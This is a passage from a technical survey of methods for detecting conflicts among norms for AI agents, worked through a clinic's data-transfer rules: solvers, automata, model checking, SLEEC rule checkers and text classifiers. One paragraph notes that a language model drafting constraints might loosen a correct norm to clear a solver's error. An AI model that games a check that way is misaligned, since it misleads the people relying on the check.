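Both 30 and 45 are multiples of 15, so the right-hand side of the second equation is always a multiple of 15. But 516 is not (34 × 15 is 510), so the schedules never coincide. If the request had started six days earlier, on 26 May 2027, both schedules would have included that day and coincided every 90 days after it.

Two schedules share a date exactly when the gap between their starting points is a multiple of the greatest common divisor of their periods. Schedules that share dates can still conflict if the policies also restrict the date range, because every shared date may fall outside it.

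As it stands, this test could not represent N5, because Mustafa and colleagues treat a recurrence as a series of single points in time, while N5 forbids writing for a whole hour each night. Their method also checks only whether an offer and a request can be satisfied together, which is a separate task from finding a clash between a permission and a prohibition.

To test the method, they wrote 72 problems in 15 categories and gave them to four automated reasoners, with 20 seconds for each problem. Z3 and cvc5 solved all 72. Vampire solved 62, failing on schedules that never coincide and on some problems about whole sequences of events. E solved 48 and does not support the integer arithmetic that the other 24 need. None of the four returned a wrong verdict.

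The agreement between the reasoners is good evidence that the translation into logic is correct. But Mustafa and colleagues wrote both the problems and the expected answers, so the agreement doesn't show how many conflicts the method would find in real contracts. Z3 or cvc5 is the safer choice of reasoner if the norms contain recurring dates or sequences.

### An automaton for N4 and N5

Intervals are enough when the times are known. In May, nobody knows when the research agent will send its files, so a checker has to consider every possible sequence of actions. An automaton, which consists of states and moves between them, makes this manageable by grouping all the histories that leave the agent in the same position.

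The following automaton covers N4 and N5. For simplicity, it leaves out a second transfer while an audit entry is still due.

| State | If the agent sends | If the agent writes | As time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open:** store open, no entry due | Owed | Open | at 22:00: Closed |
| **Owed:** store open, entry due | – | Open | at 22:00: Trapped; after 60 seconds: breaks N4 |
| **Closed:** 22:00 until just before 22:59, no entry due | Trapped | breaks N5 | at 22:59: Last minute |
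| **Last minute:** 22:59 to 23:00, no entry due | Waiting | breaks N5 | at 23:00: Open |
| **Waiting:** 22:59 to 23:00, entry due after the store opens | – | breaks N5 | at 23:00: Owed |
| **Trapped:** entry due before the store opens | – | breaks N5 | after 60 seconds: breaks N4 |

"Trapped" is a dead state because every move out of it breaks a norm. An agent enters it by sending a file while the store is closed. It can also enter it by sending a file just before the store closes and not logging it in time, which is easier to overlook. For example, an agent that sends a file at 21:59:30 has only half a minute to log it before it is trapped at 22:00.

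The table also shows that an agent can avoid the conflict. It can cycle through the other states forever if it never sends from "Closed" and always writes promptly from "Owed". In "Waiting", N4 and N5 both apply to the same act, but the agent only has to wait.

A program finds dead states by working backwards. It first marks every state in which all moves break a norm. It then marks every state from which all moves either break a norm or lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no new states to mark. If it marks the starting state, the conflict is unavoidable. If it marks only states that no sequence of moves can reach, the conflict is unreachable.

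The checker for CL, the contract language from 2007, uses an automaton of this kind. According to Santos and colleagues, the automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the contract, and a conflict appears as a state where the only option is to violate the contract. Besides the usual clashes with prohibitions, the checker looks for two obligations to perform mutually exclusive acts, and for an obligation to perform one such act and a permission to perform the other. The procedure is complete and always terminates. But CL has to count time in ticks. With one tick per second, N5 alone would last 3,600 ticks, although four or five different situations are enough to describe the night.

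### Enumerating event sequences in InstAL

The InstAL tools use answer set programming to generate the possible sequences of events and look for those that lead to a conflict between institutions, each with its own norms. According to Santos and colleagues, the program reports a conflict when a fact is true in one institution and false in another at the same moment. If N4 and N5 belonged to different institutions, that fact might be that the agent is permitted to write to the audit store.

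This test is broader than a search for dead states. It could report a transfer at 22:59:30 as well as one at 22:15, even though the agent can still comply after the 22:59:30 transfer by waiting for the store to open. Users of such a tool should therefore check each reported trace to see whether the agent could still comply.

Enumeration also takes much more computation as the sequences get longer. With ten kinds of event, there are a million sequences of six events and ten billion sequences of ten. A solver does not need to examine them one by one, but the designer usually has to set a maximum length, and the solver will not find a conflict that needs more events than that.

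### Model checking

A model checker is a program that explores a system's possible behaviour to determine whether the system has a given property. If the property fails, the checker usually returns a sequence of events as a counterexample. ROMAS, a tool for designing multi-agent systems, uses the model checker SPIN to look for conflicts between norms.

Model checkers need the property as a formula. In the special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe the temporal logics that researchers use for this. One of them, computation tree logic, has symbols for what happens along the different futures of a state:

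- AF*p*: in every future, *p* becomes true at some point.
- EF*p*: in at least one future, *p* becomes true at some point.
- EG*p*: in at least one future, *p* is true all the time.

Let *v* mean that the agent has broken a norm, now or earlier. A trap is then a state where ¬*v* ∧ AF*v* is true, since the agent has not broken a norm but will do so in every future. The three kinds of conflict differ in what is true at the start:

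| Kind of conflict | True at the start |
|---|---|
| Unavoidable | AF*v* |
| Reachable but avoidable | EG¬*v*, and EF(¬*v* ∧ AF*v*) |
| Unreachable | not EF(¬*v* ∧ AF*v*) |

SPIN uses linear temporal logic, in which a formula describes one run of the system at a time. This is enough to identify an unavoidable conflict. The designer uses SPIN to check whether every run breaks a norm. If some run doesn't, SPIN returns a counterexample in which the agent complies with every norm. Finding a trap requires a formula that compares the different ways a run could continue, which can be written in computation tree logic but not in linear temporal logic.

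The answer also depends on the model of the agents. Someone might describe the research agent as a program that sends files only during office hours, and the model checker would then correctly conclude that it never enters the trap. If a language model controls the agent, this description is a guess. It is safer to let the modelled agent make any tool call at any time, except calls that a hard constraint blocks. The checker may then find some conflicts that never occur, but unexpected behaviour by the agent will not cause it to miss one.

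### Testing one scenario

Testing a single sequence of events takes much less work. In *Detection of Runtime Normative Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems based on Execution Scenarios* (Belchior and da Silva, 2017), the designer describes a scenario and the method finds the conflicts that would arise in it. The paper focuses on norms whose active periods depend on the order of events.

In one abstract example, one norm forbids an agent from performing an act after event X, and another obliges it to perform the same act before event Y. If Y happens first, the obligation ends before the prohibition starts, so the norms don't conflict. If X happens first, both norms apply between X and Y, and the method reports a conflict. A program given only the two norms can't determine which case will occur.

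The second case is not necessarily a trap, however. An agent that performs the act before X fulfils the obligation without breaking the prohibition.

A more detailed example concerns a child called Riley. He must do his homework, and once he has done it he may play a game. He must clean his room before lunch, and if he fails to do so he may not play. He also may not play during lunch. The designer enters three facts: Riley does his homework at time 10, starts lunch at time 20 and finishes it at time 30. The program works out the rest:

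| Norm about playing | Active period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | from 10 | he has done his homework |
| Prohibition during lunch | 20 to 30 | he is having lunch |
| Prohibition as a penalty | from 20 | he has not cleaned his room |

The permission conflicts with both prohibitions. Both conflicts are weak, because Riley can choose not to play. If he had cleaned his room at time 15, only the conflict during lunch would remain. The order of events matters even for simple norms, because fulfilling or violating one norm can make another start to apply.

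The published rule for detecting conflicts between obligations and prohibitions requires the obligation to start before the prohibition. If the research agent sends a file at 22:15, N4's obligation begins 15 minutes after N5 takes effect, so the rule would not detect the conflict. The clinic would need a second rule for cases where the prohibition starts first. The method also does not support recurring conditions, so N5 could cover only one night.

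The biggest limitation is that the designer has to think of the scenario. Testing a scenario can confirm a suspicion that late transfers are a problem, but a designer who has never thought about the backup will probably test a transfer at 15:00 and find nothing wrong. Belchior and da Silva leave generating scenarios automatically to future work.

### SLEEC rules

The checkers for SLEEC rules do search for such situations automatically. SLEEC stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural", and the rules are mostly for care robots and other autonomous systems that deal with people. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the rules determine how a system responds to particular circumstances rather than its overall goals.

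A rule has the form "when trigger then response". "Within" adds a time limit, "unless" an exception, and "otherwise" a fallback that applies if the first response does not happen in time. Triggers and responses are events, such as a request or an action. Conditions can also use measures, which are values that the system can read at any time, such as whether a patient is dressed. N4 and N5 could look like this:

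```
N4  when SendOutside  then WriteAudit      within 60 seconds
N5  when BackupStarts then not WriteAudit  within 60 minutes
```

The time limit in N5 includes both end points, so this version also forbids writing at exactly 23:00:00. A transfer at 22:59:00 would therefore conflict, though one a second later would not. The language has obligations to do or not do something, but no permissions, so it cannot express N3.

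Exceptions can have exceptions. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a robot must open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. If the user is undressed but highly distressed, the robot opens them anyway. Some earlier formalisations treated "unless" as a logical "or", which causes inconsistencies when several exceptions follow one another. The paper therefore represents exceptions as an ordered chain, in which each condition leads to its own response.

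Getir Yaman and colleagues developed SLEECVAL, the first of the two main checkers. According to *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025), it translates the rules into tock-CSP, a formal language for processes in which each `tock` event marks the passing of one unit of time, and the model checker FDR analyses the result. FDR looks for conflicts, which are pairs of rules that no implementation could always obey together, according to *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026). It also looks for redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other. If the clinic added a rule requiring an audit entry within five minutes of a transfer, N4 would make it redundant.

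### Situational conflicts

The second checker, LEGOS-SLEEC, examines a whole set of rules at once. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. A rule has a vacuous conflict if triggering it always causes some rule to be broken. For example, one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it to open them within 40 minutes of the same request. A rule has a situational conflict if triggering it makes a violation unavoidable only in some circumstances.

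Two artificial rules illustrate the second kind. When the robot has called for support, it must open the curtains within 40 minutes. When a dressed user asks it to open the curtains, it must keep them closed for 30 minutes. Suppose the call comes at minute 1 and the request at minute 11. The robot must then open the curtains by minute 41 and keep them closed until minute 41. At minute 10, it could still have avoided the conflict by opening them.

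A situational conflict is therefore a trap in the sense used for N4 and N5. By definition, the system has broken no rule up to that moment, but every continuation breaks one. To find such moments, Feng and colleagues rely on SLEEC time limits having no gaps. A required response is impossible if prohibitions cover all the time left for it. For a transfer at 22:15, N4 allows until 22:16 for the response, and N5 prohibits it for that whole minute. LEGOS-SLEEC translates this condition into a logical formula, and a solver searches for a situation that makes it true.

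Every situation found in this way is a real conflict between the rules as written, but the search can miss some conflicts because it considers a rule only if something blocks that rule's own response. If a request from the university obliges the agent to send a file, nothing blocks the sending, and the conflict arises only after the agent has sent the file and N4 applies. Feng and colleagues do not cover conflicts that arise through such a chain. The checker should still report that N4 can become impossible to obey, but somebody would have to notice that the agent cannot avoid this if it obeys the university's request.

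Many SLEEC rules are triggered by events outside the system's control. In a vital-signs monitoring example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), the rules conflict if a user asks the system to stop monitoring while the assessed risk is high, and at the same time asks for privacy and does not agree to involve anyone else. The system cannot prevent this, so its designers have to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

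LEGOS-SLEEC can also check whether the rules allow something the system is supposed to do. In another example from Feng and colleagues, a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a patient's fall and leave the patient within 15 minutes of the call. These rules are consistent. But if the robot is also supposed to stay with a fallen patient for at least 30 minutes, the rules prevent it, because the robot must leave within 25 minutes of the fall. The tool can also check whether the rules allow undesirable behaviour.

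The order of these checks matters because the later ones leave out any situation where a conflict remains, as no behaviour there satisfies all the rules. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends removing vacuous conflicts first, then situational ones, then rules that are too strict or too lax, and redundancies last.

### What the SLEEC case studies found

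Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including care robots, a drone that detects tree diseases, a hospital triage tool and a system that monitors drivers' attention. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, worked in small teams to write 233 rules, between 15 and 39 for each system. Feng and colleagues report 62 issues in these rules, including conflicts, redundancies and rules that were too strict or too lax. *LEGOS-SLEEC*, a later paper on the tool by Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), reports 40 issues for what appears to be the same 233 rules and does not explain the difference.

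The teams had met to review and agree on their rules before the analysis, so the tool found problems that people from several professions had missed in a careful reading. This is better evidence than a worked example with a known conflict. But the people who wrote the rules were also co-authors of the paper, although they had not developed the method. Feng and colleagues did not compare their issue counts with SLEECVAL's, because the two tools define issues differently.

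A report of a situational conflict contains a sequence of events and highlights the conflicting clauses. In one case, a smoke alarm goes off while a person who has not agreed to an emergency call is lying on the floor, and one rule blocks the response that another requires. The early reports also listed every measure at every moment, which made them hard to read. Kolyakov and colleagues kept only the measures that occur in the conflicting rules, which reduced the number for the care robot from 15 to 3.

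A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor tested the shorter reports. All four understood and resolved conflicts faster with the new version, and the psychologist needed less than half the time. The sample is very small, though, and each person worked on different systems with the two versions. The new version also completed rules automatically as people typed, which probably accounts for some of the time saved.

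The solver can also contain mistakes. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) reports a bug in how LEGOS, the solver behind the tool, handled variables with the same name. The bug was found because cvc5 gave a different answer to the same problem. A clinic could check especially important norms with two independent solvers.

### What remains to be checked at runtime

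If a check before deployment proves that two norms cannot both be satisfied, that result holds whatever happens later, unless somebody amends a norm or corrects a fact. Mustafa and colleagues prove for their method that when an offer and a request conflict, no actual use of the data complies with both.

If a check finds no conflict, at least one course of action complies with all the norms, but the agents may not take it. For example, the two libraries' limits of 30 and 10 days are compatible because a reader can finish within 10 days, but a reader who is still using the manuscript on day 12 complies with the first limit and breaks the second. Before the reader starts, a program can only determine that compliance is possible. Afterwards, it can calculate the elapsed time from the actual dates and compare it with the limits, without any search.

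N4 and N5 pass a test that requires only that some behaviour satisfy both, because any afternoon transfer does. The clinic still has to know at 22:15 whether an agent is about to send something. A monitor that checks only for violations would raise its first alarm when the agent writes to the closed store or when the 60 seconds run out. By then it is too late to comply. A monitor that tracks the automaton's states can detect that sending from "Closed" leads to "Trapped" and hold the file until 22:59.

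## Checking three or more norms together

All the conflicts among N1 to N5 involve two norms. Suppose the clinic adds three norms about the delivery of the trial dataset, which is a single file of 12 GB:

- **N6:** The research agent must send the trial dataset by the portal or by courier.
- **N7:** The portal may not carry files over 10 GB.
- **N8:** Couriers may not carry patient data.

The agent can comply with any two of these norms:

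| Norms | A way to comply |
|---|---|
| N6 and N7 | Send the dataset by courier |
| N6 and N8 | Send it by the portal |
| N7 and N8 | Do not send it |
| N6, N7 and N8 | None |

N6 requires the transfer to go by either the portal or the courier. N7 rules out the portal because the file is too large, and N8 rules out the courier because the dataset contains patient data. The pairwise checkers in the survey by Santos and colleagues would all miss this conflict, however good their ontologies. They could detect a separate conflict between N6 and N1, which forbids the transfer by any route.

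### Trying every combination

A conflict checker from 2018 was the first program its designers knew of that examined more than two norms at once. They give an example of three norms that conflict only in combination: an agent must wear a red shirt, may not wear red trousers, and must wear a shirt and trousers of the same colour.

A norm in the checker's language has a modality, a context (an organisation or environment), an addressee, an act, and dates on which it starts and stops. The act can be a bare verb or can include an object and attributes. Only acts with both an object and attributes take part in the checks of three or more norms. The norm about matching colours becomes two entries that share a variable:

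```
O  wear shirt     (colour = {red})
F  wear trousers  (colour = {red})
O  wear shirt     (colour = {X})
O  wear trousers  (colour = {X})
```

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Put norms with the same context, addressee and act into one group. The program compares norms only within a group.
2. Make a copy of each norm as a permission. The duty to wear a red shirt becomes a permission to wear one, and the ban on red trousers becomes a permission to wear trousers of any other colour.
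3. Go through every combination of norms in the group, starting with pairs and ending with the whole group. If the norms are active at the same time and no attribute values fit all the permissions, report a conflict.

In the example, *X* has to be red for the shirt and some other colour for the trousers, so the program reports a conflict.

The checker could not use N6 to N8 as they stand. They concern the research agent, the portal and the couriers, so the first step would put them into different groups. The clinic would have to rewrite them as norms for one agent:

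```
O  send trial_dataset  (channel = {portal, courier})
F  send trial_dataset  (channel = {portal})
F  send trial_dataset  (channel = {courier})
```

The checker would find this conflict, but whoever wrote the last two lines has already worked out that 12 GB is over the limit and that the dataset contains patient data. The designers left indirect conflicts to future work.

Turning every norm into a permission also hides the difference between strong and weak conflicts. In a rescue example, helicopter A must move to areas 6, 8 and 10, helicopter B may move to areas 5, 7 and 9, and a third norm permits both to move to the same area. The checker reports a conflict because the two lists have no area in common. But helicopter A can visit its areas while helicopter B stays on the ground, without either breaking a norm.

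The designers tested the checker on 40 handwritten norms about clothing. It reported 625 conflicts, and they confirmed by hand that the list was complete and contained no false conflicts. Of these, 510 came from combinations of only 13 norms. The number is probably so high because adding any norm to a conflicting set produces another conflicting set, which the program counts again. So someone at a clinic would have to read hundreds of reports to find a few causes.

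The checker's running time depends mostly on the size of the largest group of norms. With 14 random norms, it took half a second when the largest group had five, and nearly eight minutes when all 14 were in one group. Each norm added to a group doubles the number of combinations, so a group of 20 would take more than eight hours at that rate. A hundred norms make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and almost four million sets of four.

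### Asking a solver about the whole set

A solver can test the whole set without listing the combinations. The clinic writes each norm as a condition that is true if everyone complies, adds the relevant facts, and asks whether everything can be true at once:

```
N6  portal or courier
N7  if portal then size <= 10
N8  if courier then not patient_data
F1  size = 12
F2  patient_data
```

N7 and F1 exclude the portal, and N8 and F2 exclude the courier. Together, these exclusions contradict N6, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". If nobody had recorded F1, the solver could set the dataset size to 5 GB and report no conflict, so this method depends on domain knowledge as much as the pairwise methods do.

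For a handbook of a hundred norms, the answer "unsatisfiable" is of little use by itself. The clinic also needs to know which norms are responsible, and a minimal unsatisfiable subset identifies them. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) defines it for a set of constraints *C* and a background *B* that is satisfiable by itself. Here *C* contains the norms and *B* the facts. A subset *C*\* of *C* is minimal and unsatisfiable if

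- *B* ∪ *C*\* is unsatisfiable, and
- *B* ∪ (*C*\* without *c*) is satisfiable for every *c* in *C*\*.

The norms in *C*\* therefore conflict, and the conflict disappears if any one of them is removed. Deletion filtering is the simplest way to find such a subset. The program removes one norm at a time and asks the solver about the rest. If the rest is still unsatisfiable, the norm stays out. Otherwise the program puts it back. With N4 to N8 it works like this:

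| Norm removed | Can the rest hold together? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| N4 | No | Leaves N4 out |
| N5 | No | Leaves N5 out |
| N6 | Yes, if the agent does not send the dataset | Puts N6 back |
| N7 | Yes, if it goes by the portal | Puts N7 back |
| N8 | Yes, if it goes by courier | Puts N8 back |

The result is N6, N7 and N8, after five questions to the solver. A hundred norms would need at most a hundred questions.

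A set of norms can have several minimal subsets, and they can differ in size. If the clinic also included N1 and N2, there would be three: {N1, N2}, {N1, N6} and {N6, N7, N8}. The program returns only one, and which one depends on the order in which it removes the norms. The clinic should therefore repair that conflict and run the check again, repeating this until the solver finds the whole set satisfiable.

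Many solvers can also return an "unsat core" directly. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), which looks for contradictions between a language model's answers, defines a core as any unsatisfiable subset. By this definition, a core could include norms that aren't part of the conflict, such as N4, and someone might waste time trying to amend them. Deletion filtering can remove these norms from the core.

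### From the subset to a repair

Changing any one of the three norms can end the conflict. The clinic could add another route to N6, raise the limit in N7, or let couriers carry encrypted patient data under N8. Changing N4 or N5 would not help.

The program can also treat the facts as removable, in which case it returns N6, N7, N8, F1 and F2. This may suggest an easier repair. N7 limits the size of each file, so the research agent could split the dataset into two 6 GB files. Whether this is acceptable depends on why the portal has a limit.

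*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) automates the search for such repairs in financial law. It treats the statutes as hard constraints and the facts of the case as soft ones, and the solver Z3 looks for a solution that satisfies every statute while changing as few facts as possible. In one regulatory case, the core identified violations of two articles, which matched the authority's decision.

The smallest change is not always sensible. For N6 to N8, Z3's output could be a smaller file or a dataset without patient data, and each would count as a single change. An employee who took the second option literally might just remove the label "patient data", and the checker would then stop reporting the conflict even though the file still contained the patients' data.

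A language model that drafts norms can make a similar mistake. In *From Errors to Proofs*, a model writes constraints and receives the minimal subset if they are unsatisfiable. The paper argues that a model told only that the solver found nothing is likely to abandon the correct answer, which may be that the problem has no solution. A model that had translated N7 correctly might loosen it to clear the error message. The clinic should therefore have a person compare the norms in the subset with their source sentences before anyone changes the translation.

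In LEGOS-SLEEC, Feng and colleagues derive the diagnosis of a conflict from the solver's proof that the rules are unsatisfiable.

### Rules that block each other

Rules can also make a task impossible without contradicting each other. Suppose the clinic's agents need two tools to start a transfer, and each tool has a rule:

- Block `register_transfer` until `approve_transfer` has run.
- Block `approve_transfer` until `register_transfer` has run.

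Together, the two rules prevent both tools from ever running, although each rule passes inspection by itself because the tools exist and the rule does not block its own remedy. A solver would still find the two rules satisfiable, because an agent that never starts a transfer breaks neither.

Yu and colleagues built a file with two rules of this kind from NOMOS's own vocabulary, and NOMOS loaded it without complaint. To find such a deadlock, a program has to ask which tools can ever run:

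1. Mark every tool that is free to run at the start.
2. Mark a blocked tool if, for each rule that blocks it, a marked tool or a person can lift the block.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing new to mark.

Tools still unmarked can never run. A marked tool may still become unable to run if a condition can lapse, for example if a failed call uses up the customer's confirmation. The program has to search sequences of calls to detect this.

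A deadlock can also arise while an activity is under way. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* describes a system that is monitoring a patient outdoors when the patient's consent changes to rule out tracking. Stopping the tracking would defeat the monitoring goal, so the controller can neither continue nor stop it. LEGOS-SLEEC reports the rules responsible, which the designers can trace to the underlying values.

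### Redundant norms and norms that never apply

A norm is redundant if removing it would not allow any new behaviour. Suppose someone at the clinic adds a norm that no file of patient data over 10 GB may go by the portal or by courier. N7 already forbids sending such files by the portal, and N8 forbids sending them by courier, so together they make the new norm redundant. Neither does so alone, so comparing norms in pairs would not reveal the redundancy.

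*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* describes a redundancy test that negates one rule, keeps the others and uses a solver to check whether the result is satisfiable. Here the solver would look for a large file of patient data that goes by the portal or by courier without violating N7 or N8. It would find none, so the new norm is redundant.

This test is useful only after the clinic repairs its conflicts. While N6, N7 and N8 conflict, nothing satisfies all three, so the solver will report every other norm as redundant, even N4.

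Deleting a redundant norm makes a handbook easier to maintain, but the norm may stop being redundant if other norms change. If the clinic later lets couriers carry encrypted patient data, the extra norm would again forbid something that no other norm does. It is worth asking the norm's author whether they intended that.

To find norms that never apply, the program checks whether each norm's activation condition is compatible with the facts. A norm about Sunday deliveries never applies if the couriers work only on weekdays. Such a norm does no harm, but it may point to a typing error or an outdated fact.

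Other norms can also keep a norm from applying. Suppose a courier who takes patient data must sign a receipt. While N8 is in force, this duty arises only after someone has broken N8. Under Kolyakov and colleagues' definition, the receipt rule has a vacuous conflict, but it could be a deliberate contrary-to-duty obligation. A checker should therefore report whether it is the facts or other norms that prevent a norm from applying.

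### Why a complete guarantee is intractable

N6 to N8 form a fixed list. Finding conflicts becomes much harder when agents' actions create new norms. In *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems*, Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues (2007) study an online marketplace with separate activities for negotiation, payment, delivery and so on. Each activity has a changing list of messages, obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and what happens in one activity can add a norm to another. For example, once a client has paid for some copper, a rule obliges the warehouse manager to confirm its delivery. If the manager is already banned from confirming deliveries to that client, the two norms conflict.

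To analyse such systems, Gaertner and colleagues translate them into coloured Petri nets. A Petri net consists of places that hold tokens and transitions that remove tokens from some places and add them to others. In a coloured net, each token also carries data. Here the places are activities, the tokens are norms and messages, and the transitions are the rules that create or remove norms. Gaertner and colleagues then consider three questions:

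| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there a conflict at this moment? | Polynomial time |
| Will one arise as the existing norms spread, if the agents do nothing more? | Polynomial time |
| Could the agents ever cause one? | Intractable |

The first question is easy partly because "conflict" here means an obligation and a prohibition on the same message, so a program only has to compare norms in pairs. The third question amounts to the reachability problem, which is to decide whether a Petri net can ever enter a given kind of state. Gaertner and colleagues cite a result that this problem is NP-complete for ordinary Petri nets, which would mean that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. That result may understate the difficulty, since reachability in unrestricted Petri nets is known to be much harder.

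The proof has a small gap. Translating norms into Petri nets shows that a method for checking the nets would also work for checking the norms. To show that checking the norms is just as hard, the proof would also have to express hard Petri net problems as systems of norms and agents. Gaertner and colleagues do not spell out this step, but it is plausible because the agents' protocols in their model can be Petri nets.

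The result means that designers should not expect a method that quickly gives a complete answer for every system of this kind, though some systems may still be easy to check. SAT is also NP-complete, and SAT solvers routinely solve large practical cases. Gaertner and colleagues reasonably conclude that systems need a way to handle conflicts at runtime, but that does not replace checking the clinic's norms in May.

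### Keeping the check manageable

Restricting the language can reduce the work. Gaertner and colleagues hoped to identify families of norm structures that are easier to check, such as those without cycles, where no norm can lead back to itself through a chain of others. The clinic's norms are close to this. Sending a file creates a duty to write to the audit store, but writing to the store creates no further duty.

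Another way is to limit the number of steps. Anand and colleagues do this in MANTRA by giving the solver, Z3, a separate copy of the system's state for each step. If the agent calls a tool at step *i*, the tool's preconditions must hold in copy *i*, and its effects must appear in copy *i* + 1. Z3 can then search all sequences up to the chosen length, which should be longer than the longest task the agents normally carry out.

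The clinic can also limit its checks to what has changed. If the existing norms had no conflict, every minimal unsatisfiable subset that appears after a norm is added must contain that norm. A 101st norm creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new triples, whereas rechecking every triple would mean checking 166,650. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* applies the same idea to a model's answers by adding them to the solver one at a time and extracting a core as soon as they become unsatisfiable.

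In *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems*, Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues (2011) use a similar approach while agents are running. Their algorithm compares each new obligation or prohibition with the norms already in force, in a single pass that takes time proportional to the number of norms. This is fast enough for runtime, but the algorithm still compares norms only in pairs, so it would accept N6, N7 and N8 one after another.

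The norms also need a new check when the facts change. For example, the trial dataset might be 9 GB in March, small enough for the research agent to send through the portal, so N6 to N8 are compatible. If it grows to 12 GB by May, the three norms conflict, although nobody has edited them.

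## Looking for conflicts in natural-language rules

Formal checks work only on formalised norms, and some collections of rules are too large to formalise. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) counts nearly 20,000 sections in about 84 policy documents of a single US police department. Other rules, such as the documents that govern a language model's general behaviour, are meant to stay in prose. In both cases a program can search the text for conflicts, though it will miss some and report others that don't exist.

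### From text to a list of suspects

The search has four steps:

1. **Find the normative sentences.** A program picks out the sentences that oblige, forbid or permit something.
2. **Pair them.** It selects pairs of sentences or sections to compare.
3. **Classify each pair.** A trained classifier or a language model decides whether the two conflict.
4. **Review the hits.** A person reads each reported pair and decides whether the conflict is real.

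The first step can lose rules without anyone noticing. *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (Ichida and Meneguzzi, 2021) describes an earlier program that recognised a norm in a contract by its named party, its modal verb (such as "shall" or "may") and a description of behaviour. The clinic's sentence "Health records stay in the clinic" has no modal verb, so this program would skip it. Language models make similar mistakes. The one Baker and colleagues used to extract requirements left out "Sworn personnel work ten hours a day, four days a week", which reads like a description.

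The main problem in the second step is cost. Twenty thousand sections make about 200 million pairs, and having a language model judge them all would cost roughly half a million dollars at the price per pair that Baker and colleagues paid for their cheaper system.

### Early work on contracts

Before language models could do the classifying, researchers trained smaller programs on examples. Real conflicts were hard to find in published contracts, so Aires, Granada and colleagues (2019), in *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations*, had volunteers create them. A web tool picked a norm from a contract at random and made a copy, which the volunteer edited until it conflicted with the original. Together with 111 conflicts from an earlier collection, this gave 228 conflicting pairs, alongside 11,329 pairs without a conflict:

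| Type of conflict | Example, shortened | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Modality: same wording, different modality | The specifications may be amended / shall not be amended | 97 |
| Structure: different modality and different wording | Inquiries shall go to the buyer / the seller may not redirect inquiries | 61 |
| Object: same modality, different details | Deliver a prototype by 1 May / by 12 June | 30 |
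| Condition: one norm adds a condition | Meet all legal standards / meet them only if previously agreed | 40 |

Aires and colleagues used Sent2Vec to turn each norm into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sent2Vec averages the embeddings of the words in the sentence. They joined the embeddings of the two norms and trained a standard classifier on them. Its accuracy was 77% at identifying the type of a known conflict, and 70% when the task also included recognising pairs without a conflict. Subtracting one embedding from the other instead of joining them lowered these figures to 55% and 63%.

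Accuracy varied by conflict type. An older neural network, which compared the norms letter by letter, recognised only modality conflicts and pairs without a conflict. The newer classifier recognised other types too, but it tended to label most conflicts as modality conflicts, the most common type in the corpus. Its averaging also discards most of the word order, so it would represent "the buyer must pay the seller" and "the seller must pay the buyer" in nearly the same way.

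Ichida and Meneguzzi tested a network trained on 570,000 pairs of everyday sentences to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It could detect a contradiction between "will own" and "shall not own" even when the rest of the wording differed. But it gave a 92% probability that holding an arbitration in Tampa implies holding it in St. Petersburg, Florida. It also classified "shall deliver" as implying "may deliver". That inference is valid in standard deontic logic, but the pair is marked as a conflict in the corpus.

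### What planted conflicts cannot show

When a volunteer edits a copy of a norm, the two sentences look alike, and a classifier can learn to detect the copying. Aires and colleagues noticed that the older network tended to classify two norms as conflicting whenever they began with the same characters. N1 and N2 conflict because two people who didn't know of each other wrote about the same transfer, and their sentences share almost no words. Success on edited copies is therefore weak evidence that a program would find the conflict between N1 and N2.

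Half of the test pairs were conflicts, compared with about 2% of the whole corpus. A program that wrongly flags one harmless pair in ten would score reasonably well on this balanced test, but in a long contract it would report hundreds of false conflicts and only a few real ones.

Some of the planted conflicts are also doubtful, and Aires and colleagues did not check them. In one pair, the norms give a company different deadlines for delivering its prototype, 1 May and 12 June, but delivering it by 1 May meets both. In another pair, one norm requires a company to report a "Triggering Event" and the other forbids it to report "any regular event". These conflict only if a triggering event counts as a regular event.

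### Language models on contracts and privacy policies

Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, used a language model to plant defects in more than 7,500 contracts. They then asked four models, including the one that planted the defects, whether a document contained any. When the defects were contradictions between clauses, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 90% of the defective contracts in one of the two collections, but only 48% of the contracts it flagged were defective. These figures imply that about half the documents had a defect, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done slightly better.

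On a scale from 0 to 5, automated judges gave the models' explanations about 4 for clarity but only between 1.4 and 2.6 for completeness. All the models tested are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

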